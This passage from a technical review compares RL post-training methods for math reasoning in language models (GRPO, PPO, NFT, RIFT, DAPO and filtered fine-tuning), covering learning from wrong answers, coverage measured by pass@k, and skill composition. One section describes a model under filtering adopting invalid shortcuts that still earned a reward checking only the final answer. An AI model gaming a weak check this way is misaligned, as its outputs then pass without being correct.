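| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
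| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only by penalizing wrong answers gained 12.5 points on MATH with one attempt per problem, 0.6 points less than with GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers matched the starting model, while the one trained only on correct answers scored 5.7 points lower.

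Discarding the wrong answers had little effect on single-answer accuracy, though, and hurt performance mainly over repeated attempts. Training on correct answers alone was 2.2 points behind GRPO on MATH but slightly ahead on the two competition benchmarks, 11.6% to 10.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.6% to 61.7% on AMC 2023. Those two benchmarks are small, so the leads mean little, but they are evidence against the idea that learning from wrong answers is essential for accuracy.

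Entropy followed the same pattern, dropping quickly when the model trained on correct answers alone and staying close to the starting model's when it trained on wrong answers alone. PPO and GRPO fell in between. Xiong and colleagues had also seen entropy fall faster without wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, training on correct answers alone also produced the largest share of training problems with eight correct responses out of eight. Without a baseline, the trainer kept reinforcing all eight, and random drift can narrow the policy under these conditions.

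### Why a penalty can leave good habits intact

A wrong solution contains many correct steps, so one might expect penalties to damage them. Zhu and colleagues explain why the damage is limited by looking at individual tokens. If the model sampled token y with probability π_y, one update on its log-probability changes the logits z by

$$\Delta z_y = \pm(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \mp\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

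with the upper signs for a correct response and the lower signs for a wrong one. (Their own formulas have an extra factor of π_y, because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, but the argument is the same.)

Response 7 to the bakery problem correctly multiplies 12 by 15 to get 180, but then wrongly subtracts 17 to get 173. Suppose the model gives the token "180" a probability of 0.98 and the token "173" a probability of 0.30. An equal penalty on both tokens lowers the logit of "180" by 0.02 and that of "173" by 0.70. The probability of "180" therefore barely changes, while that of "173" drops substantially.

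The other tokens gain in proportion to their current probabilities. If "163" has a probability of 0.60, its logit rises by 0.60, while an absurd continuation with a probability of 0.0001 gains almost nothing. An entropy bonus, the usual way to keep a policy varied, is less selective because it raises tokens for being rare, whether they are promising or nonsense. In the three-response example, it would raise B's logit by 0.14 and A's by 0.09, even if B were wrong.

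As long as the samples are fresh, these penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before it answers or skip this "thinking" stage. They trained it in the non-thinking mode. On MATH, training on wrong answers alone brought pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the original model scored in its thinking mode. Training on correct answers alone did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k. Zhu and colleagues interpret these results to mean that imitation reinforced the model's dominant way of answering, while penalties let it move to a better one that it already had.

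These conditions favour penalising wrong answers, since both models came from the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is also slightly uneven, because only those two runs had a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When training used wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, which did not happen when correct answers kept a tenth of their weight.

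### A supervised loss that uses wrong answers

Chen and colleagues asked whether supervised learning could use wrong answers too. Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), starts from the fact that the policy that wrote the samples is a mixture of its correct and wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^{+} + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here p is the pass rate, π⁺ is the old policy conditioned on success, and π⁻ is the same policy conditioned on failure. Filtering trains the model π_θ to match π⁺. But anyone who knows π_old and p can work out π⁻ from π⁺, so each candidate for π⁺ implies a distribution of wrong answers:

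$$\pi^{-}_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - p\,\pi_\theta}{1-p}$$

NFT fits this implied distribution to the wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood and fits π_θ itself to the correct ones, without needing a second network.

The three-response example shows how this lowers the probability of C. The pass rate is 0.40 and C starts at 0.60, so C's implied probability among wrong answers is (0.60 − 0.40 × 0.60)/0.60, or 0.60. It should be 1, because every wrong answer is C. If the model lowers its own probability of C to 0.30, the implied probability rises to 0.80, and it reaches 1 when the model never answers C. Training that raises the implied probability of wrong answers therefore lowers the model's own probability of giving them. Because the implied probability cannot exceed 1, the loss is bounded below, unlike a penalty on the logarithm of C's own probability.

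NFT has a baseline even though none was explicitly added. At the first update on fresh samples, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of −p/(1 − p). For the bakery problem, where three of the eight answers are correct, the weights are +1 and −0.6. They sum to zero across the eight answers, as they would after subtracting the average reward. NFT can also weight each prompt as a whole. Multiplying by √((1 − p)/p) gives +1.29 and −0.77, which are exactly GRPO's advantages. The methods then differ only once the samples become stale, when GRPO clips a token's gradient and NFT reduces it gradually.

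Chen and colleagues compared the methods on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems. DAPO, the strongest of their reinforcement-learning baselines, is a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit and skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
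| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Online filtering | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT did about as well as DAPO, so what the method is called matters little. Chen and colleagues attribute most of filtering's shortfall to its not using wrong answers. Still, filtering alone achieved 78% of NFT's gain on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one.

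The remaining gap on the larger model was mostly on competition problems. Filtering scored 29.9% on AIME 2024, against 37.8% for NFT and 44.1% for DAPO. On the easier AMC 2023, it scored 92.4%, slightly above DAPO's 90.9%. Entropy fell under filtering and rose under NFT and DAPO. The trainer dropped prompts with only correct answers in these runs, so random drift on solved problems cannot fully explain why filtering narrows a policy.

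Learning from wrong answers may not account for the full difference between filtering and NFT either. The filtering run weighted all prompts equally, while NFT gave more weight to prompts with a low pass rate. Chen and colleagues found that this weighting improved accuracy. A filtering run with the same weights would separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers matter more for larger models, because the gap grew from 3.4 points with the smaller model to 6.4 with the larger. But the models differed in two other ways that could each have changed the gap. Only the smaller model had been specialised for mathematics, and its answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, against 16,000 or more for the larger.

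### Information or variety

Wrong answers could help in two ways. They may contain information about which steps lead to failure, or penalising them may simply keep the policy varied, so that later samples remain useful. Online experiments cannot easily separate these effects, because a more varied policy also produces better training data. With a fixed set of samples, wrong answers cannot help in the second way, because training draws no new samples.

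*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study of this kind. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on new mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sampled up to 100 answers per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept at most four correct and varied ones. Fine-tuning on these answers improved accuracy as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems would have.

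Training on more correct answers to the same problems did not always help, and could hurt. Setlur and colleagues argue that this is because correct solutions can contain irrelevant or mistaken steps, which the model learns to imitate. Suppose several correct solutions to the bakery problem begin by remarking that 15 is more than a dozen. Filtering reinforces the remark along with the arithmetic. Penalising wrong solutions cancels this effect if they contain the remark just as often. With unlimited fresh samples, filtering alone would not reinforce a useless remark on average, but a model trained repeatedly on four solutions can easily pick it up.

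The benefit of wrong answers depended heavily on how the trainer used them. Pairing arbitrary correct and wrong solutions in DPO brought little improvement as the number of problems grew. Setlur and colleagues got much better results by locating the "first pit" in each wrong solution, the step after which the model's continuations usually fail. They cut the solution off at that step and used it as the rejected half of the pair. In response 5 to the bakery problem, the pit is the multiplication, which gives 12 × 15 as 170. In response 7, it is the subtraction. This method improved results about as much as having eight times as much synthetic data. They also show that it is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that gives each step its own advantage, so the eightfold figure reflects both the use of wrong answers and finer credit than GRPO gives.

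*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test on fixed samples. It drew eight answers per problem from the starting model, once, and trained on all of them, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. The loss uses the logarithm of the probability for correct answers, as in filtering, but the probability itself for wrong ones, which limits the penalty. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks and the share of training problems that had both correct and wrong answers.

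| Model and training problems | Starting model | Filtering | RIFT | Problems with both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 57.6 |
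| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 86.6 |

RIFT beat filtering in all six comparisons, by about 2 to 11 points. Within each set of training problems, its lead was larger where more problems had both right and wrong answers, as expected if the model learns from the contrast between them.

Learning from wrong answers may not explain all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained the filtering baseline with a learning rate five times as high as their own method's, which could have caused it to overfit. The penalty for wrong answers may also be very weak. Its gradient is proportional to the probability of the whole wrong answer, which is about 0.00004 for a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95. If the training code follows the published formula literally, wrong answers would hardly affect the model. Changing their reward from −0.2 to −0.8 made almost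 no difference to accuracy (37.5% and 37.2%), which is consistent with a weak penalty but also with Liu and colleagues' view that the method is robust. Training the filtering baseline with the lower learning rate would settle whether wrong answers account for the improvement.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* still provides the best evidence from fixed samples that wrong answers can improve training. In its experiment, adding suitably weighted wrong answers to the correct ones clearly beat training on the correct ones alone. Because the samples were fixed, a more varied policy could not have improved them.

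If wrong answers carry information, some should be more useful than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plausible but wrong solutions by rewarding it for coherent reasoning and an incorrect final answer. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO pairs for three models that had already been trained with GRPO. The preferred answers were each model's own correct solutions. Training on these pairs improved all three models, by about two points on average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. None of the other sources of wrong answers they tried, including ordinary rejected samples, improved all three. This supports the idea that wrong answers carry information, but only for a further stage of training after reinforcement learning, and the plausible mistakes often came from a different model than the one being trained.

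Variety also matters. Xiong and colleagues made online filtering more effective late in training just by loosening a clipping limit, without using wrong answers. The two explanations are compatible. The large loss in pass@256 that Zhu and colleagues measured looks more like a loss of variety than a lack of information, since the starting model could already solve those problems.

### When the starting model is weak

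Most of these experiments used Qwen models on mathematics, where the starting model often finds a correct answer within a few attempts. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 updates with DAPO, with only the model's correct answers, or with only its wrong ones. SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of computer-generated logic puzzle. The figures are percentages.

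| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Both (DAPO) | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from wrong answers alone, but adding wrong answers to the correct ones raised Qwen's accuracy from 24.8% to 42.6% and Llama's from 13.0% to 21.0%. Wrong answers mattered less for Qwen on MATH-500, where correct answers alone achieved 98% of DAPO's gain.

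A variant of the three-response example shows why penalties need a baseline when the model is weak. Suppose the only correct answer, A, has a probability of 0.02, and two wrong answers, C and D, have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.38. Penalising C raises D's logit by 0.38 and A's by only 0.02, so most of the probability C loses goes to D. The next time D is drawn, the penalty moves most of that probability back to C. The average update still favours A, but its variance is 0.47, about sixteen times that of training on correct answers only. Using the pass rate as a baseline reduces the variance to about the same level as training on correct answers only.

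This also explains why the ranking can change with the task. Training on correct answers alone amounts to a baseline of 0, which suits a model that nearly always fails. Training on wrong answers alone amounts to a baseline of 1, which suits a model that nearly always succeeds. The group average rises from 0 towards 1 as the model improves. This may be why DAPO did best on the puzzles, since it could start from a few rare successes and still use the failures later. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that learning from wrong answers is a form of pruning, which works only if the model already has good answers to fall back on.

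The way Wu and colleagues set up the test may partly explain their result on the puzzles. They removed one kind of answer from DAPO and left its other settings alone. If they also kept its normalised advantages, the run on wrong answers was at a disadvantage on hard prompts. For a prompt with one correct answer in sixteen, the part of the update from correct answers then contributes fifteen times as much expected improvement as the part from wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, which used raw rewards, the two parts had equal expected effects.

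Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone is enough only when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. Their Llama results on mathematics fit this conclusion less well. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet training on wrong answers alone did slightly better than training on correct ones alone on MATH-500, 36.9% to 35.7%, and equally well on AIME 2024. All the gains were small, so the comparison is weak evidence about either kind of answer.

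The puzzle results also weaken the claim that variety is enough. Training on wrong answers alone kept Qwen's entropy high on both mathematics and the puzzles. It produced an accurate model on mathematics, but accuracy on the puzzles did not change, and nearly all the answers were still wrong.

### How strongly to penalise

Penalties can also be too strong. In NFT, the penalty on a token in a wrong answer grows if the token becomes more probable than it was at sampling. At a pass rate of one half, the penalty doubles when the probability has risen by 50% and grows tenfold when it has risen by 90%. Chen and colleagues found that letting the penalty grow this way lowered accuracy, so by default they cap it at its initial strength.

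One likely source of the harm is the steps that wrong and correct answers share, where their gradients partly oppose each other. *ResRL* (2026) analyses this interference in the output layer, which produces the logits, and reweights each token's advantage by how closely the representations of wrong answers resemble those of correct ones. The effect of a token's own probability, which protects the confident multiplication, limits the interference but does not remove it. Xiong and colleagues found with plain REINFORCE that penalties can also do harm on prompts with no correct answer in the group.

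Successful methods differ in how they balance correct and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues got their best results when they gave each wrong answer ten times the weight of a correct one, whereas Liu and colleagues gave each correct answer five times the reward of a wrong one. The age of the samples probably explains some of the difference, because Zhu and colleagues kept drawing new responses while Liu and colleagues used a single set drawn before training began. Arnal and colleagues' analysis also supports giving correct answers more weight when the samples are old.

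## Finding answers the starting model rarely gives

With both filtered fine-tuning and GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem until it solves it at least once. Online reinforcement learning would therefore have a further advantage if it found correct answers that the starting model almost never gives. It does this in controlled experiments where a model learns to combine simple skills. On standard mathematics benchmarks, however, it mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and it can make the model less likely to solve some of the hardest ones.

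### Possible answers and findable answers

Researchers often ask whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the starting model's support, which is the set of responses that the starting model gives a probability above zero. A language model gives every token some probability at every step, so its support technically contains every response that fits within the length limit. Some sampling settings rule responses out, for example by considering only the few most probable tokens at each step. But the usual limit is the number of samples, because training draws too few to be likely to find a correct answer with a probability of one in a billion.

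Coverage is the probability that the model gives to correct responses, and it determines how many samples it takes to find one. With a pass rate of p, the first correct response takes 1/p samples on average. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the pass rate is about 0.001 and the search takes about a thousand samples. If the model gets each step right one time in ten, the search takes ten billion.

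People who say that online reinforcement learning explores better than filtering can mean quite different things:

- It samples from a policy that has already improved, so problems that were once too hard come within reach.
- It keeps the policy more varied, so later samples include more approaches.
- It deliberately seeks out responses unlike those it has seen.

Standard GRPO has no term that rewards novelty. Its advantages depend only on the rewards, so a correct solution by a new method gets the same advantage as one by the usual method. It still keeps more variety than imitation does, because it penalises wrong answers. The benefit of sampling from an improved policy depends on how much training on one problem helps the model solve others.

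### When other problems help

Suppose the starting model's pass rate on a problem is 0.001 and the trainer can draw at most 192 samples, the number Chaudhry's filtering drew for most prompts. Single-round filtering draws all of them from the starting model, so the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999^192, or 17%.

Online training spreads the same samples over the whole run. If training on other problems raises the pass rate to 0.02 halfway through, the chance becomes

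$$1 - 0.999^{96} \times 0.98^{96} \approx 0.87$$

A modest improvement in the underlying skills can raise the pass rate twentyfold. In the ten-step solution, the model only has to get each step right 68% of the time instead of 50%. It could learn to do this from easier problems that use the same steps.

If training on other problems doesn't help with this one, online reinforcement learning loses its advantage. The pass rate stays at 0.001 until the model has a success to learn from, so the chance of finding a correct answer stays at 17%. Training on other problems can also hurt. If it teaches the model to abandon the approach this problem needs, and the pass rate falls to 0.0001 halfway through, the chance drops to 10%.

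Iterated and online filtering also sample from improved policies, so the example favours reinforcement learning over them only if reinforcement learning transfers more from one problem to another. Chaudhry's results suggest that it can, since training only on easy problems clearly improved accuracy on hard ones with GRPO but not with single-round filtering.

### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string, such as by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". The model has to work out the result of one function, or of several nested functions, without running code. If another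 function reverses the string, applying it after func_16 gives "saehit".

The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the individual functions through filtered fine-tuning. It attempted 50,000 single-function problems ten times each, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers dropped the problems it always solved and kept about 116,000 correct responses to the others. Before fine-tuning, they deleted the definitions from the prompts, so the model had to learn to recall what each function does from its name.

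In a second stage, with the definitions still hidden, the researchers trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning (DAPO) on single functions, on pairs of nested functions or on an equal mix of the two. They trained another copy with iterated filtering on the same pairs. So that memorising pairs would not help, they trained on combinations of one group of functions and tested on combinations of the rest. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

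| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Iterated filtering on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 | About 15 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions taught the model something general about nesting, since the model also solved problems with deeper nesting than any it had trained on. Training on single functions did not teach this, although it raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%. With rejection-sampling fine-tuning on pairs, the model barely improved after the first round.

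Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan, Chen and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify responses to three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for instance by applying only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. Filtering on pairs and reinforcement learning on single functions barely changed this pattern. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

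Extra attempts did not help the starting model catch up on five-function problems. The model trained on the mix of single functions and pairs led it by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

The skill also carried over to the arithmetic game Countdown. The researchers taught a model both the string functions and basic Countdown moves, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string problems. Accuracy on Countdown with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when the string problems included pairs of functions, but to only about 20% when they did not. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs reached about 6%, while the others were near zero. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basic Countdown moves failed completely. The 87% example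 relies on this kind of transfer, which here occurred between two different tasks.

The experiment shows less clearly why filtering failed. A shortage of correct answers is an unlikely cause, because the starting model already solved many two-function problems when it had enough attempts. The correct responses may have been poor training examples. For example, func_16 leaves the string "nar" unchanged, so a response that skips this function can still reach the correct answer and pass the filter.

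The two methods differed in other ways besides their use of wrong answers. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate of 0.000001 and drew new samples for every update. Filtering used a learning rate twenty times as high and refreshed its samples only between rounds. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

### How much the model must already know

Other experiments also found that practising skills separately is rarely enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills less reliably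 improves performance on combined tasks.

Training on combinations also works on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after reinforcement learning on the joined problems and 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original ones. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters improved by 10 to 27 points. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that a model trained on Countdown could solve larger problems and build expressions of shapes absent from its training. It learned some shapes much later than others, and remained unreliable on expressions that nest mainly to the right. None of these experiments compared reinforcement learning with filtering.

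*Select and Improve* (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion with chains of small problems in finite-field arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved the model substantially if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it did not improve the model, even though the model could solve the parts separately. The paper notes the tension with the string-function results.

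The difficulty of the training problems may explain the apparent conflict. Llama could already solve some two-function problems before its second stage. A model that has never seen a chain may almost never complete one with three or more parts, so nearly every group of samples would contain only wrong answers. In that case, a few demonstrations or some reinforcement learning on two-part chains would be enough to get training started.

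### Fewer problems solved with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

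The same pattern appeared within a single run. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and held back another 821 for testing. The figures are percentages.

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
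| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by about 3 points. With only eight responses per problem, GRPO rarely got a gradient from the hardest problems, while all the other problems kept changing the model.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose it raises the pass rate on one problem from 0.10 to 0.60 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because a model that solves the second problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail all 256.

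Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems the models could solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, where guessing is hardly possible, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

The starting model can solve hard problems through sound reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the GSM8K problems that the models solved least often. The starting model gave at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

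On two AIME problems, researchers measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the starting model. These responses were about as probable as the starting model's own more typical ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model, although two problems are a small basis for that claim.

The trained model's loss of variety explains part of the decline. Raising its sampling temperature to match the starting model's entropy improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of eight during training also helped a little. All six reinforcement-learning algorithms tested gave similar results.

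These experiments compare reinforcement learning with the starting model, so they do not show that filtering would have done better. Direct comparisons suggest that if reinforcement learning narrows a model's coverage, filtering narrows it at least as much. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on correct answers lowered pass@256 more than GRPO did, and in Chaudhry's experiment neither method raised pass@64.

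### What pass@k can detect

Pass@256 mainly shows whether a pass rate is well above or well below 1 in 256. It hardly changes when a model goes from solving a problem 2% of the time to 90%, although anyone using the model would notice. It also hardly changes when the rate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which could be the start of a new skill. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would also solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so any boundary drawn with pass@k depends on k, the number of attempts allowed.

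Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results come from testing on problems that the starting model can already solve with enough attempts, so reinforcement learning provides little incentive to learn anything new. This is a fair objection for MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% before training. It is weaker for Omni-MATH, where about a third of the problems were still unsolved after 256 attempts. That left plenty of room for improvement, but the score fell after GRPO training. Their other argument, that training has to reward combining skills, could still apply to Omni-MATH.

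Another reply is that most runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues' run is evidence against this, since pass@256 kept falling between 150 and 450 updates, but 450 updates may not count as prolonged.

### Shortcuts that can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch so that they would know what it had learned in pretraining. In pretraining, the model learned to rewrite strings by fixed rules. Three of the rules turn "nd" into "q", "iq" into "s" and "qs" into "a", so the model can reduce "ndiq" to "qiq", then to "qs" and finally to "a". Afterwards, it had to reduce longer strings to a given letter within 256 tokens.

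On the harder problems, even the best step-by-step solution exceeded the limit, so the model needed shortcuts missing from its pretraining data, such as turning "nds" directly into "a". The reward checked only the format and the final letter, which meant an invalid shortcut could also earn it. The researchers could check every step against the rules afterwards.

GRPO and online filtering ran under nearly identical conditions, with the same prompts, optimiser and batch size and four fresh responses per prompt. This comparison is therefore better controlled than the one with string functions. Filtering improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it, as Xiong and colleagues had seen on mathematics. The final gap was largest on the hardest problems.

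The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each, so its average pass rate on them was below 0.01% with 95% confidence. After GRPO training on only easier problems, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 iterations, and most of the shortcuts it used late in training were ones it had found earlier.

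Filtering did not fail for lack of exploration. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how GRPO treats any feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt are correct, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The advantages of all responses with the feature then add up to

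$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^{+}}{n} - \frac{k^{-}}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO reinforces a shortcut only if it is more common among correct responses than among wrong ones. Suppose all four responses to a prompt use an invalid shortcut and one of them reaches the right letter by luck. The correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each. These sum to zero, so the shortcut gets no net reinforcement. Filtering keeps only the lucky response, so training on it reinforces the shortcut.

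As with useless remarks in correct solutions, filtering would correct this mistake on average but can fail with small samples. Imitating responses without the shortcut makes the shortcut less likely, but those responses become rarer as the shortcut spreads.

Both methods depend on suitable pretraining data. When that data rarely contained several reductions in a row, GRPO did not reliably produce shortcuts, even if single reductions were just as frequent overall. With a higher token limit, the starting model might have solved some of the hard problems step by step, so GRPO may have taught it a shorter method more than it extended the set of problems it could solve.

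Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the GRPO part of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. The harder circuits again needed shortcuts. The starting model rarely solved these circuits in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27 of 40 within 16 attempts when the solution had to be one line shorter than the step-by-step version, and 4 of 40 when it had to be four lines shorter.

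The model applied the shortcuts it had needed in training to new variables without error. It also used a closely related shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, though no training problem had required it. It found the shortcut on none of the eleven circuits that called for a different kind of simplification.

### Widening a model's coverage

More recent work on ordinary mathematics mostly confirms that GRPO narrows coverage. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K. The GRPO-trained models scored lower than the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. They also tried evolution strategies, which randomly change a model's weights and move them towards the versions that score best. This raised pass@1 less than GRPO, but on average it also raised pass@16 and pass@32. Training only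 on a verifier's rewards therefore does not always narrow coverage.

Training on another model's solutions can widen coverage further. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each problem. They then chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved in 256, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions. Next they trained it with GRPO, and they repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Although there were very few demonstrations, they gave the model information that its own samples lacked. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its starting model at every number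 of attempts.

Help can also come from a weaker model. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model continue partial solutions written by a model with only one or two billion parameters. They did this for a fifth of the training prompts and used plain GRPO for the rest. The trained models generally did better than with GRPO alone, and the improvement grew with the number of attempts. A much weaker model probably has little to teach about mathematics, so the benefit more likely comes from unfamiliar openings that lead the larger model to try approaches it rarely uses.

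### When filtering depends on coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse mathematically how many samples such a search needs. Their setting has no verifier. The model scores its own responses by the log-probability it gives them, and training, which they call sharpening, is meant to make it produce its most probable response. That response can still be rare in samples, because a huge number of others share the remaining probability. Finding it resembles finding a rare correct answer, so the results are a useful guide to training with a verifier, though they do not apply directly.

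Their measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y*(x) is the best response to prompt x and π₀ is the starting model. This is the average number of samples needed to draw the best response once, and the hardest prompts dominate it. If the best response has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501, even though a typical sample is the best response a quarter of the time.

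Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples from the starting model and scores those samples needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient in the worst case. Filtering, which here means keeping the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt and imitating it, succeeds with

$$m = O\left(\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

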